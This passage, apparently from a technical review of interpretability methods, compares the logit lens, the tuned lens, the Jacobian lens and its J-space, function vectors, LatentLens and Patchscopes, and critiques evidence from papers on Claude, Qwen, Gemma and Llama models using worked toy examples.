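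Broader support comes from 24 two-answer concepts on five models, where the plain lens's peak accuracy predicts the strength of steering with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens never detects and steering never moves. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 10%, the correlation is only about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but at least 0.84 on the two Qwen models and Llama-8B.

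### Heads, feed-forward outputs and weights

Katz and Belinkov also had a practical reason for keeping the plain lens. They wanted to read smaller parts of the model, but the trained corrections apply to hidden states between layers.

Much of this practice follows Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. A feed-forward update is a weighted sum of fixed vectors $v_i$ from the layer's second weight matrix, with coefficients $m_i$ that depend on the input. Leaving aside the final normalisation, its contribution to the logits splits up in the same way:

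$$W_U f_\ell = \sum_i m_i\,(W_U v_i)$$

Each $W_U v_i$ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and computing it doesn't require running the model on any text. Geva and colleagues found that many of these vectors promote a recognisable concept. They used this finding to reduce GPT-2's toxicity by almost 50%, which is some evidence that the lists of words reflect what the vectors do. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the practice to attention weights, reading the query matrix together with the key matrix, and the value matrix together with the output matrix.

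Not every vector in a transformer uses the hidden state's coordinates. An attention head first forms a weighted sum of "value" vectors from earlier positions, and an output matrix $W_O$ then converts it into an update to the hidden state. Katz and Belinkov took 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 Medium answers correctly and compared each head's top 50 tokens with the top 50 for the whole layer's output. Before multiplication by $W_O$, the two lists were unrelated. After it, their overlap grew with depth, except for a drop in the final layers. The residual-connection argument predicts this result, because it gives reason to expect shared coordinates only for vectors that the model adds to the hidden state.

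Reading a component on its own can still mislead, because its top word may not be the top word after the model adds the component's output to the running sum. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the readout of the attention output at layer 10 of GPT-2 Small has "John" as its top word and gives "Mary" only about 2%. After the model adds this output to the running sum, the readout gives "Mary" almost 93%.

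How badly do corrections fit components? A translator is affine, so applying it to a sum gives

$$A_\ell(h + a) + b_\ell = A_\ell h + A_\ell a + b_\ell$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ acts on each part separately, but the offset $b_\ell$ doesn't belong to any one part. For heads, one can use the matrix and drop the offset. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) does this in one of its checks. A weight vector is harder to handle, because it doesn't come from any particular text and there is no final output for its readout to match. Katz and Belinkov's point therefore holds for weights but is too strong for heads.

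Gema and colleagues looked for heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the answer doesn't repeat the wording of the question. Such a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and promote the name "Yuki". Their main method uses the plain readout, taking the dot product of the head's output with the answer token's row of $W_U$. It then compares the contribution from the relevant passage with the contribution from the rest of the text.

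They then disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing each head's query with an average one. The model's score on a retrieval benchmark, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.401 to 0.000, but it recalled known facts and did simple arithmetic as well as usual. The retrieval score also fell to near zero in four of the other five models. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads chosen by the best existing method, which uses where heads attend, lowered the score to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. This is strong evidence that the plain readout can find components that matter, at least as a group.

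Gema and colleagues tried the tuned version only on Gemma-3-27B, where its results were mixed. Its top-ranked heads were in the same late layers as the plain version's, plus two at layer 11. When only a few heads were disabled, those ranked highest by the plain version did more damage, but the tuned ranking was better at larger numbers. Gema and colleagues also point out that any linear readout, trained or not, will miss a head whose contribution becomes the answer only after a later feed-forward layer transforms it.

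### Comparing candidate answers

Many uses of the plain lens compare only two or three candidate answers, which removes some distortions. In the earlier worked example, a shared offset of (3, 0, 0, 0) put "the" at the top of the list, but "Paris" stayed ahead of "Rome", by 1.20 instead of 1.90. The comparison would fail only if the offset favoured one of the candidates.

*Surrogate Fidelity* relies on such a comparison. It takes yes-or-no reading questions, deletes one sentence at a time from the prompt, and records the change in the gap between the logits for "true" and "false". It then computes the squared correlation ($r^2$) of these changes between pairs of models. With the plain lens on five Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, $r^2$ stays below about 0.08 for the first 55% of the layers and reaches about 0.40 at the end.

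The tuned-lens check described earlier was meant to test whether this pattern came from the lens, and it found no significant effect. The researchers trained the tuned lenses on separate questions from the same dataset and made 569 deletions in the held-out prompts. They call the check exploratory, partly because the amount of training also differed between models. It used a single random seed, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

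We might also expect a null result here because a squared correlation doesn't change when all of a model's scores are shifted or multiplied by a constant, so it ignores much of what a tuned lens repairs. The same study shows that the plain lens estimates the full output distribution poorly, with the median divergence from the final output dropping below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers. I think this supports using the plain lens to compare models in this way, but not taking its probabilities at face value.

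The character-counting study, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, relies more heavily on the lens. It gives models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with answers of 1, 2 or 3, and most models do little better than chance. Yet linear classifiers trained on the hidden states at the word's last token recover the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers. The study uses the plain lens to find where the answer gets lost, by tracking the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the right one.

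In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap widens by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last feed-forward part, 9 at the last layer's attention heads and 8 at that layer's feed-forward part. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the change, about 7.5 points, comes from the last feed-forward part. The researchers conclude that late components suppress a correct answer.

This conclusion seems less certain to me than the measurements. The averages come from about 100 prompts, with high variance. The model answered all of these prompts wrongly, so the gap had to end up positive. If earlier layers spread their probability thinly over many tokens, the gap would start near zero and widen even if nothing suppressed the right answer. A change of coordinates in the last layer could have a similar effect.

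In a separate experiment, the researchers copied activations from a run on one prompt into a run on an altered version of that prompt. They found one last-layer attention head in Qwen2.5-3B that consistently pushed against the right answer. This gives some support to the finding about attention, but not to the larger claim about the feed-forward parts.

### Where the plain readout needs correction

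Katz and Belinkov concede that early layers seem to align less well with the final output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that the plain lens has zero accuracy for roughly the first 70–80% of the layers in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, then improves sharply. A tuned lens makes answers appear two to five layers earlier.

A small nonlinear network trained on the right answers can decode some of them from much earlier layers still. On Gemma-2-2B, it continues sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" with 91% accuracy at layer 5, while the plain lens scores zero until layer 18. The network may have partly learned to continue the sequences itself, so this doesn't show that Gemma has the answer by layer 5. But it makes it risky to conclude that a layer lacks the answer because the plain readout doesn't show it. Kongmanee (2025), who relies on the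 plain lens to study GPT-2 in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, likewise notes that a high score is informative but a low one doesn't mean the answer can't be decoded from that layer.

The evidence on which model families need correction is patchy. The plain lens works fairly well on GPT-2, and the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 results in *Surrogate Fidelity* still held with a tuned lens. The tuned lens helped in Gemma-2-2B's middle layers but mostly made the readout worse at the image positions that Krojer and colleagues tested.

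*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* also draws conclusions about architecture from the last layer, where the plain lens's accuracy collapses on some models. A tuned lens fixes this on Qwen but not on Gemma, which the paper takes as a sign that Gemma's last layer has a different structure. (On Pythia, the tuned lens removes the problem according to the main text, but has a neutral effect according to the appendix.) I'm skeptical of the inference about architecture. Applied to the true last hidden state, the plain lens is the model's own output step, so its accuracy there must equal the model's. A collapse points to a problem with how the researcher extracted or normalised the state, such as applying the final normalisation twice.

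These studies cover few models and use different measures, so they don't show how to predict from a model's architecture whether the plain lens will work. Anyone using it on a new model can instead repeat the main result with a tuned lens on held-out text, ideally with more prompts and seeds than *Surrogate Fidelity* used.

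## The view that a correction should measure causal effect

Plain and tuned readouts show which words are associated with a hidden state, but they don't measure how the state affects the model's output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues base a correction on that effect, called the Jacobian lens (J-lens). It uses average derivatives to translate a hidden state before the usual readout.

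### What a Jacobian measures

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes with an input. If raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, the derivative is 2. An earlier hidden state and the last one each have thousands of coordinates, and the Jacobian is the matrix that holds the derivative for every pair. Its entry in row 2, column 4 is the rate at which the second coordinate of the last state changes with the fourth coordinate of the earlier one.

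In the four-coordinate model used earlier, this matrix can correct for representational drift. Suppose again that a layer stores evidence for "Paris" in the fourth coordinate, and later layers move it to the second. They turn $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ into $(h_1, h_2 + h_4, h_3, 0)$, so the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

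Multiplying the state (1, 0, 0, 3) by this matrix gives (1, 3, 0, 0). The readout then assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.60, whereas the plain lens assigned "the" a probability of 0.64.

A translator trained on the final output could learn the same matrix, but the two methods give different results when a word tends to follow a state without being caused by it. In the earlier example, a trained translator learned to read the state (1, 0, 3, 0) as "Paris" instead of "Rome" because later layers usually changed the answer. Suppose the change comes from an attention head that adds 4 to the second coordinate in response to something earlier in the text. Changing the third coordinate slightly doesn't affect what the head adds, so the derivative of that addition with respect to the third coordinate is zero, and a readout based on derivatives still gives "Rome".

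*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), a commentary that Anthropic invited from an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the same point using basketball as an example. A regression predicts what the last layer will probably contain if the model is in a context about basketball, so it also picks up whatever later layers usually compute in such contexts. A derivative measures what the model would be more likely to say if the state contained very slightly more "basketball".

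This doesn't fully protect against reading too far ahead. If later layers actually compute "Paris" from the "Rome" direction in most texts, the derivative isn't zero and the readout will move towards "Paris" as well.

### Building the lens

For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues compute one square matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

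Here $t$ is the position of the hidden state, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over both, and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. The readout is then

$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, $J_\ell h_\ell$ equals $h_\ell$ and the method is the same as the logit lens. *JLence*, a one-person reproduction on open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, checked this numerically and found no difference between the two outputs.

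At the last layer, the matrix reduces to the identity by itself, apart from a scaling factor. A final-layer state has no layers above it, so changing it affects no other position. The derivative is therefore the identity for $t' = t$ and zero for every later $t'$. Averaged over all pairs of positions in a text of $S$ tokens, this gives $2/(S+1)$ times the identity, or about 0.016 for 128 tokens. The final normalisation removes the factor, and the J-lens returns the model's own output. (The code that Gurnee and colleagues published sums over later positions instead of averaging, as *REVEAL* (2026) notes. For prompts of equal length this should also change only the scale.)

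In practice, they usually take derivatives of the second-to-last layer's state, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. The lens then leaves out whatever the last layer does.

The formula has no constant term, because a derivative describes only the response to a small change. The J-lens nevertheless applies it to the whole state, including the part that all states share. Suppose later layers always subtract the shared offset (3, 0, 0, 0) from the earlier example. The Jacobian is then the identity, so the J-lens leaves "the" in first place, as the logit lens does, whereas the tuned lens could correct it.

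Computing the matrix requires no training, but it takes many backward passes, which are also used to compute derivatives during training. Each pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer at once. A model with 1,600 coordinates, like the largest GPT-2, needs 1,600 passes per prompt, or 1.6 million for a thousand prompts.

Far fewer prompts seem to be enough. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens already beat the other two lenses on their tests with 10 prompts, and that more data brought modest gains. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared the geometry of the word vectors across layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, and found nearly the same pattern of similarity with 100 prompts as with 1,000. Nanda used four prompts to fit a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, but did not check the result very hard. Once a lens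 is fitted, a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, plus the usual output step.

### Why average, and why over later tokens

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a model's general tendency to say a word with how that prompt uses the concept. For example, in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the "spider" direction should raise the score of "8", so the Jacobian would link that direction to "8". Most texts that mention spiders don't involve counting legs, so averaging over many texts should weaken the link to "8" and keep the link to "spider".

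This works only if the model represents "spider" along roughly the same direction in different texts. Nanda gives a reason to expect that. Many parts of the network may write a concept into the hidden state and many others may read it, which is easier if they all use the same direction. A concept that only one part writes and only one part reads could be stored along any direction, and the J-lens would probably miss it.

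Mathematical work also supports this view. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that averaging Jacobians favours directions whose effect is consistent across contexts and token positions, though the average need not resemble the Jacobian of any single text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) links the average Jacobian to the best linear readout when hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, an assumption that outlier coordinates violate.

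The derivatives include later tokens because models often retrieve information before they use it. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", according to Nanda, along with other facts such as "Chicago". "Basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan", so a derivative restricted to that position would give it little weight. But attention carries the information forward to the position where the model outputs "basketball". The derivatives are computed on a fixed text, so they don't count effects that would result from the model writing a different word.

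It is not quite clear how much this choice matters. Gurnee and colleagues say their qualitative results are robust to it. Nanda concludes from the same ablations that same-position versions only mildly outperform the logit lens, and that most of the measured advantage therefore comes from later tokens. Both could be right if test scores depend mostly on content that is still present in late layers, where the logit lens already works well.

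Including later tokens changes what the ranked list means. The logit lens returns a distribution over the next token, whereas the J-lens ranks the words that a state tends to make the model produce, now or later, averaged over texts. Its output still sums to one, but it isn't a latent prediction in the sense used so far, and a score of 30% doesn't mean that a word has a 30% chance of coming next.

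### What the lens recovers at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues renumber the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100, so that layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network. Before about layer 38, the top words are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they are usually recognisably relevant to the task. In the last few layers, the list switches to the next token.

One of their examples shows all the readable stages. They ask the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, and take readings at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly". The lists first contain "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly", the rest of the copied word. In another example, Claude Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The intermediate result 21 first ranks at the top around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the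 final layers. Katz and Belinkov wanted to see such intermediate results with the plain lens.

Some lists remain unreadable even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues say so, but haven't measured how often it happens.

They also don't know whether the noise in the first third comes from the model or the lens. The lens may be responsible, because in early layers the directions it assigns to different words crowd into a small part of the space, so it can't distinguish many different states there. Averaging could cause this crowding. If a direction has different effects in different texts, those effects partly cancel, and the average matrix leaves out a direction that the model uses.

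A separate experiment suggests that something in the model also changes at about this depth. Using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. They then tracked where the resulting state lay between the states produced by each country alone. In early layers, the state moved smoothly as they changed the mixture. From around layer 38, it stayed near one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so the boundary isn't purely an artefact of the lens. Earlier layers could still contain something readable.

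Gurnee and colleagues find that the plain logit lens agrees closely with the J-lens in the last several layers. They call it quite useful in practice and say that it captures much of the same content, though less reliably, especially in earlier layers. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial, gives a small example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. On "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) repeated its whole J-lens analysis of Minerva-7B with the plain unembedding and also found that the plain version misses content in earlier layers.

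### Word vectors and the J-space

The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes a token's logit under RMSNorm as the dot product of the hidden state with that token's vector (after folding in the gain), divided by a positive number that is the same for all tokens. The J-lens therefore differs from the logit lens only in its reference vectors, and tokens with long vectors keep their advantage.

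Each of these vectors also has a causal meaning. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), it points in the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the token's score fastest, averaged over contexts. So researchers can use the same vector to detect a word in a hidden state and to push the model towards saying it.

A vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has coordinates, and the J-lens vectors typically span the whole space. Every state is then a combination of them, so lying in their span doesn't distinguish one state from another. But Gurnee and colleagues observed that only a few of the vectors are strongly active at a time. They define the J-space as the set of all combinations of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where $k$ is usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a state is the nearest point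 in this set, and the remainder is the rest of the state.

The J-space is a union of cones, one for every possible choice of $k$ vectors, and not a linear subspace. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its members and the negative of each. In the four-coordinate model with $J$ equal to the identity and $k = 1$, both (0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0) are in the J-space, because each is a positive multiple of one word's vector. Their sum, (0, 3, 3, 0), is outside it because it requires two vectors, and (0, −3, 0, 0) is outside it because it requires a negative weight. Researchers therefore can't isolate the J-space with one fixed projection and have to work out which vectors are active in each state.

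Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states at any layer they measured, beyond what a set of random directions of the same size explains. *J-Space* warns against reading this as a share of the model's dimensions or of its information. In the earlier toy state (1, 3, 0, 100), for example, the fourth coordinate accounts for 99.9% of the squared length but contributes to no logit, while the coordinate for "Paris" accounts for less than 0.1% and decides which word comes first. If a few outlier dimensions hold much of the variance in a real model, a small share for the J-space is unsurprising and doesn't imply that it is unimportant. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance.

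### Swapping one word for another

If the words on a J-lens list affect what the model does, replacing one of them inside the hidden state should change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues ask Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranks high on the list. They work out how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors the state contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest alone. After they do this at every token position, the model answers "Rugby". In the four-coordinate model with $J$ equal to the identity, the same operation on "Paris" and "Rome" turns (1, 3, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 3, 0).

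They repeated this across 14 categories, using only replacement words that weren't already among the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement reached the top five in 88% of trials. This is good evidence that the vectors work, but it isn't very surprising, because the method selects them for their average effect on the model's output.

A harder test uses a concept vector computed without the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and the rest. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance. They then ran the swap with each part separately, scaled to the same size.

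They ran a similar experiment on questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. For the harder version, they averaged hidden states over several prompts that imply the same middle step and split the average the same way. The J-space part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

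| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: replacement in top five | Unstated middle step: answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the independent vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A small part of each vector produces most of the effect in both columns. The 28% is too large to ignore, but most of it disappears when the researchers prevent the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. This suggests that later layers rebuild the J-space version of the concept from the rest of the vector and then use it.

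The second column might also be explained by the vector for "spider" containing some of the vector for "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer at different depths. On Sonnet 4.5, the middle-step swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which is hard to explain if both swaps change the answer directly.

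When the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words across 16 kinds of question, the answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. In most of the failures, the original word had been weak in the readout before the swap.

The model also uses some information that doesn't appear in the readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it breaks lines in about the right place, which requires some estimate of their length. Yet no numbers appear in the readout, and swapping the number vectors has no effect. When the researchers ask the model how long the line is, numbers do appear, and swapping their vectors changes the answer. A measure of causal effect on what the model says can therefore miss a quantity that the model is using for something else.

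### Replications on open models

Nearly all of these results come from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't inspect. Nanda and two collaborators tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, fitting the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They skipped the first four tokens of each prompt because the hidden states there had a high norm. Massive activations often occur at the opening positions, and a few atypical states could distort an average over so little text. Gurnee and colleagues had also tried leaving out the first several tokens, but saw no meaningful improvement.

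Qwen's layers also divided into bands, but the boundaries were less clean and the middle seemed to contain two or three overlapping bands. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on which item the model named. Telling the model to hold something in mind was moderately successful at changing the readouts. The J-lens also recovered unstated concepts in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos, and swaps worked on the multilingual ones. Scores on a word-association test looked poor, but the test accepted only one answer, and on inspection relevant words ranked much higher than others. Nanda therefore counts the test as a success, though inspection is weaker evidence than the scores.

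Two tests failed, on planning rhymes and on arithmetic. Nanda thinks that experimental error or the weaker model could explain both.

The result for unstated middle steps is more troubling, because swapping the middle step changed Qwen's answers but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be related in a simple linear way. If so, the Qwen experiment can't show whether the model uses "France" to reach "Paris", and the evidence for that still comes from the Claude models. Nanda nevertheless finds the overall case persuasive.

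*JLence* tested smaller models and found that swaps could change the intended answers but sometimes changed unrelated ones too. Exchanging "France" for "China" in Gemma-2 9B changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, but it also changed its answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing. The answer to this control question stayed the same in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and changed in a 1.5-billion-parameter one, so there is no simple trend with size. A vector labelled "France" may contain a good deal of "European country", which the label alone doesn't show.

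The separation between what the J-space affects and what it doesn't also failed to reproduce. On Sonnet 4.5, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the model's answer about the language of a passage, but the model still continues the passage in Spanish. On the small models, the continuation switched to French as well. In Gemma-2 9B, removing 40 J-space directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing random directions lowered it by 31.8%. This experiment removed one fixed subspace, which isn't how Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space. But *JLence* also removed the active vectors state by state on the two Qwen models, and the random control did as much damage or more.

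## The view that the vocabulary is the wrong thing to read against

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all rank items from the model's vocabulary. A better correction for the geometry can reorder this list but can't add to it, so if a hidden state holds something that no single token expresses, the list still won't include it. Some researchers therefore use alternatives to the vocabulary, such as comparing hidden states with those from known sentences or having a language model describe them.

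### The single-token limit

Many words and names take several tokens. Krojer and colleagues give the example of "belfry", which splits into "b", "elf" and "ry". A readout of a hidden state about a belfry could rank "tower" or the fragment "b" first, but it can't return "belfry" because the vocabulary has no entry for the whole word.

A hidden state also contains much information that has little to do with the next word. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models an image and a question to answer in one word, such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?" Linear classifiers trained on the hidden states recovered nearly every detail of the scene, including the number of objects that the question didn't mention. Classifiers given only the final logits for "yes" and "no" mainly recovered things that could change the answer, such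 as noise in the image.

But the scores can hold information that doesn't show up as a word. Fedzechkina and colleagues also trained classifiers on the tuned-lens scores of the top two tokens across the layers, and these scores retained much of the detail about the image. The full set of scores should retain even more. A model computes far more logits than its hidden state has coordinates, so the logits together determine the normalised state exactly, unless many rows of $W_U$ are redundant in an unusual way. The single-token limit therefore affects someone who reads the top few words, but not necessarily a classifier trained on the scores.

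### Function vectors

Some directions in the hidden state, called function vectors, seem to represent a task instead of an answer. To build one, Nadaf runs a model on 15 prompts that each contain five worked examples, such as verbs with their past tenses, and then on the same 15 inputs without examples. The function vector is the difference between the two sets' average hidden states at the last token. Adding it to the hidden state for a new prompt often makes the model do the task without any examples in the prompt.

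Nadaf tried this on 12 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and reversing a word, with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Nadaf counted steering as a success if the model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time. The logit lens succeeded if, at its best layer, the right answer's first token was among the top ten for more than 10% of prompts.

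| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

Steering worked without a readable answer in 10 of 72 cases, though a second count in the same paper gives 14. One of the largest gaps was for capital cities on the base Llama model, where steering reached 88% with the best prompt wording and the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

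The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the lens was applied to prompts without the function vector. The base Llama model named the right capital only 8% of the time on those prompts, so a readout with no capital in it may have accurately reflected what the model would output.

Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, which is a better test. On the same model and task, the right capital was in the top ten for at most 7.8% of prompts at any layer. But at the last layer the logit lens is the model's own output step, so if the model were about to output "Paris", the lens would have to show it. The score is probably low because steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens test checks only for the answer's first token at one position. An output of "the city of Paris" would therefore count as successful steering even though the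 lens test missed the answer. Steering did make answers readable on the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where the lens's score for the colours of objects rose from 1.2% to 91.8%.

The function vectors are better evidence that reading vectors as words has limits. When Nadaf put them through the logit lens, on average only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task, depending on the model. The past-tense vector gave fragments such as "deo" and "aber", although it steered the model with over 90% accuracy. This makes sense if the vector encodes an instruction. One vector serves every verb in the test, so it can't point towards the right past tense for each, and later layers have to combine it with the verb. When the answer did become readable, it was typically 12 layers after the best layer for steering.

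The tuned-lens check closed only one of the 14 gaps, raising the lens's score for naming a word's first letter from 4.7% to 12.8% on the instruction-tuned Llama model. The check used the diagonal correction described earlier, which can't move information between coordinates, and it too read prompts without the function vector. So it doesn't show that a full tuned lens would fail on steered states.

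A small nonlinear network did better, recovering the answer in five of the ten cases. Nadaf concludes that the other five are invisible to every decoder tried, but the test is uninformative for three of them, which involve object colours. There are so few possible colours that a control network trained on shuffled answers ranked the right one in its top ten 88% to 99% of the time. The real network couldn't do much better than that, even if the state contained the colour.

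### Reading a state against other states

LatentLens, a method proposed by Krojer and colleagues, looks for a hidden state's nearest neighbours among other hidden states rather than among token vectors. They run about three million short image captions through a language model and store the hidden states of individual tokens at eight layers, with up to 20 examples of each token per layer. To read a new state, they find the stored states with the highest cosine similarity and return the captions these came from. For a patch of an image showing a church tower, one match is the state at "clocks" in the caption "large tower with clocks". That state also reflects the words before it, so it is more specific than the token vector for "clocks".

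They tested the method on image positions in 15 vision-language models. GPT-5 judged a position interpretable if at least one of the top five words was related to the image, and it agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. On average, 68% of positions were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with nearest-token reading and 24% with the logit lens. The table shows the four models on which the researchers also tried a tuned lens, which helped on only one.

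| Readout | OLMo-7B with CLIP | Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | 72.3% | 74.3% | 77.4% | 62.3% |
| Logit lens | 34.3% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Tuned lens | 25.2% | 7.4% | 6.4% | 8.9% |

These gaps are large, but the test favours LatentLens. At a position showing the printed word "couch", LatentLens returns "couch" while the logit lens returns "potato", a plausible next word. The judge scores readouts by whether they match the image, so it penalises the logit lens for predicting the next word, which is its purpose. LatentLens also draws all its candidates from image captions, while the other methods draw theirs from the whole vocabulary.

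Two of the paper's experiments help show how much the captions matter. When the component that connects the image encoder to the language model had been trained for only 100 steps, LatentLens scored 11.7%, so captions alone don't produce a high score. When the researchers trained that component only to predict whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, the score was still about 38%, but the matches were mostly a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". Some of the matches counted in the 68% may therefore carry little information about the particular patch.

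Krojer and colleagues didn't study whether these readings affect the model's behaviour. A LatentLens match shows that an image state resembles a text state, which is weaker evidence than the swaps used to test the J-lens.

### Cosine similarity between hidden states

LatentLens relies on cosine similarity, which a direction shared by all states can distort. Comparing states from different layers adds a further risk, because each layer can have its own shared offset. In the four-coordinate model used earlier, suppose one layer adds (6, 0, 0, 0) to every state and another adds nothing. A "Paris" state is then (7, 3, 0, 0) in the first layer and (1, 3, 0, 0) in the second, while a "Rome" state in the first layer is (7, 0, 3, 0). The first-layer "Paris" state has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the first-layer "Rome" state but only 0.66 with the second-layer "Paris" state, so its nearest neighbour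 is the wrong city.

This could affect one of the paper's main findings, that image states from early layers most resemble text states from middle layers. With Qwen2 and the SigLIP encoder, the best matches always came from layer 16, whichever layer the image state came from. Krojer and colleagues think that image states enter the language model in a form that text reaches only after several layers. As evidence, they show that image states change little through the early layers. But a large offset shared by all image states would also make each one look similar from layer to layer.

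The researchers also checked other parts of the geometry. Image states are often 10 to 100 times longer than text states, but cosine similarity ignores length. In the longest image states, all the coordinates were large, not just a few outliers, and the researchers found no systematic sign that outlier dimensions determined the matches. They didn't subtract the average state before comparing, which would have removed any offset the states shared.

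The similarity scores are some evidence that image and caption states don't share a dominant direction. For several models, the best matches at layer 16 cluster around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4, and a shared dominant direction would push even unrelated pairs much higher. Text states may have more in common with each other than with image states, so a shared direction could still inflate similarities when the method is used on ordinary text.

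### Asking a model to describe the state

A model can also describe a hidden state in text it generates. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the model on one prompt and saves a hidden state, then runs it on a second prompt, replaces a placeholder's hidden state with the saved one, and lets the model continue. If the second prompt is a list of names with short descriptions, the model tends to describe whatever the saved state represents. The logit lens is a special case in which the saved state goes into the last layer, so only the output step remains.

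This gets around the single-token limit. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied it to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. At the first two layers, the descriptions were of a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 5 they described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and at layer 6 they described Diana herself. A list of single tokens couldn't separate these stages so clearly.

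To predict the next token, they used a second prompt that repeats words, each paired with itself. From layer 10 upwards in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this method matched the model's final top token more often than the logit lens did. It also beat an affine correction fitted by least squares, though they didn't test the KL-trained version of the tuned lens. Below layer 10, it was no better than the logit lens.

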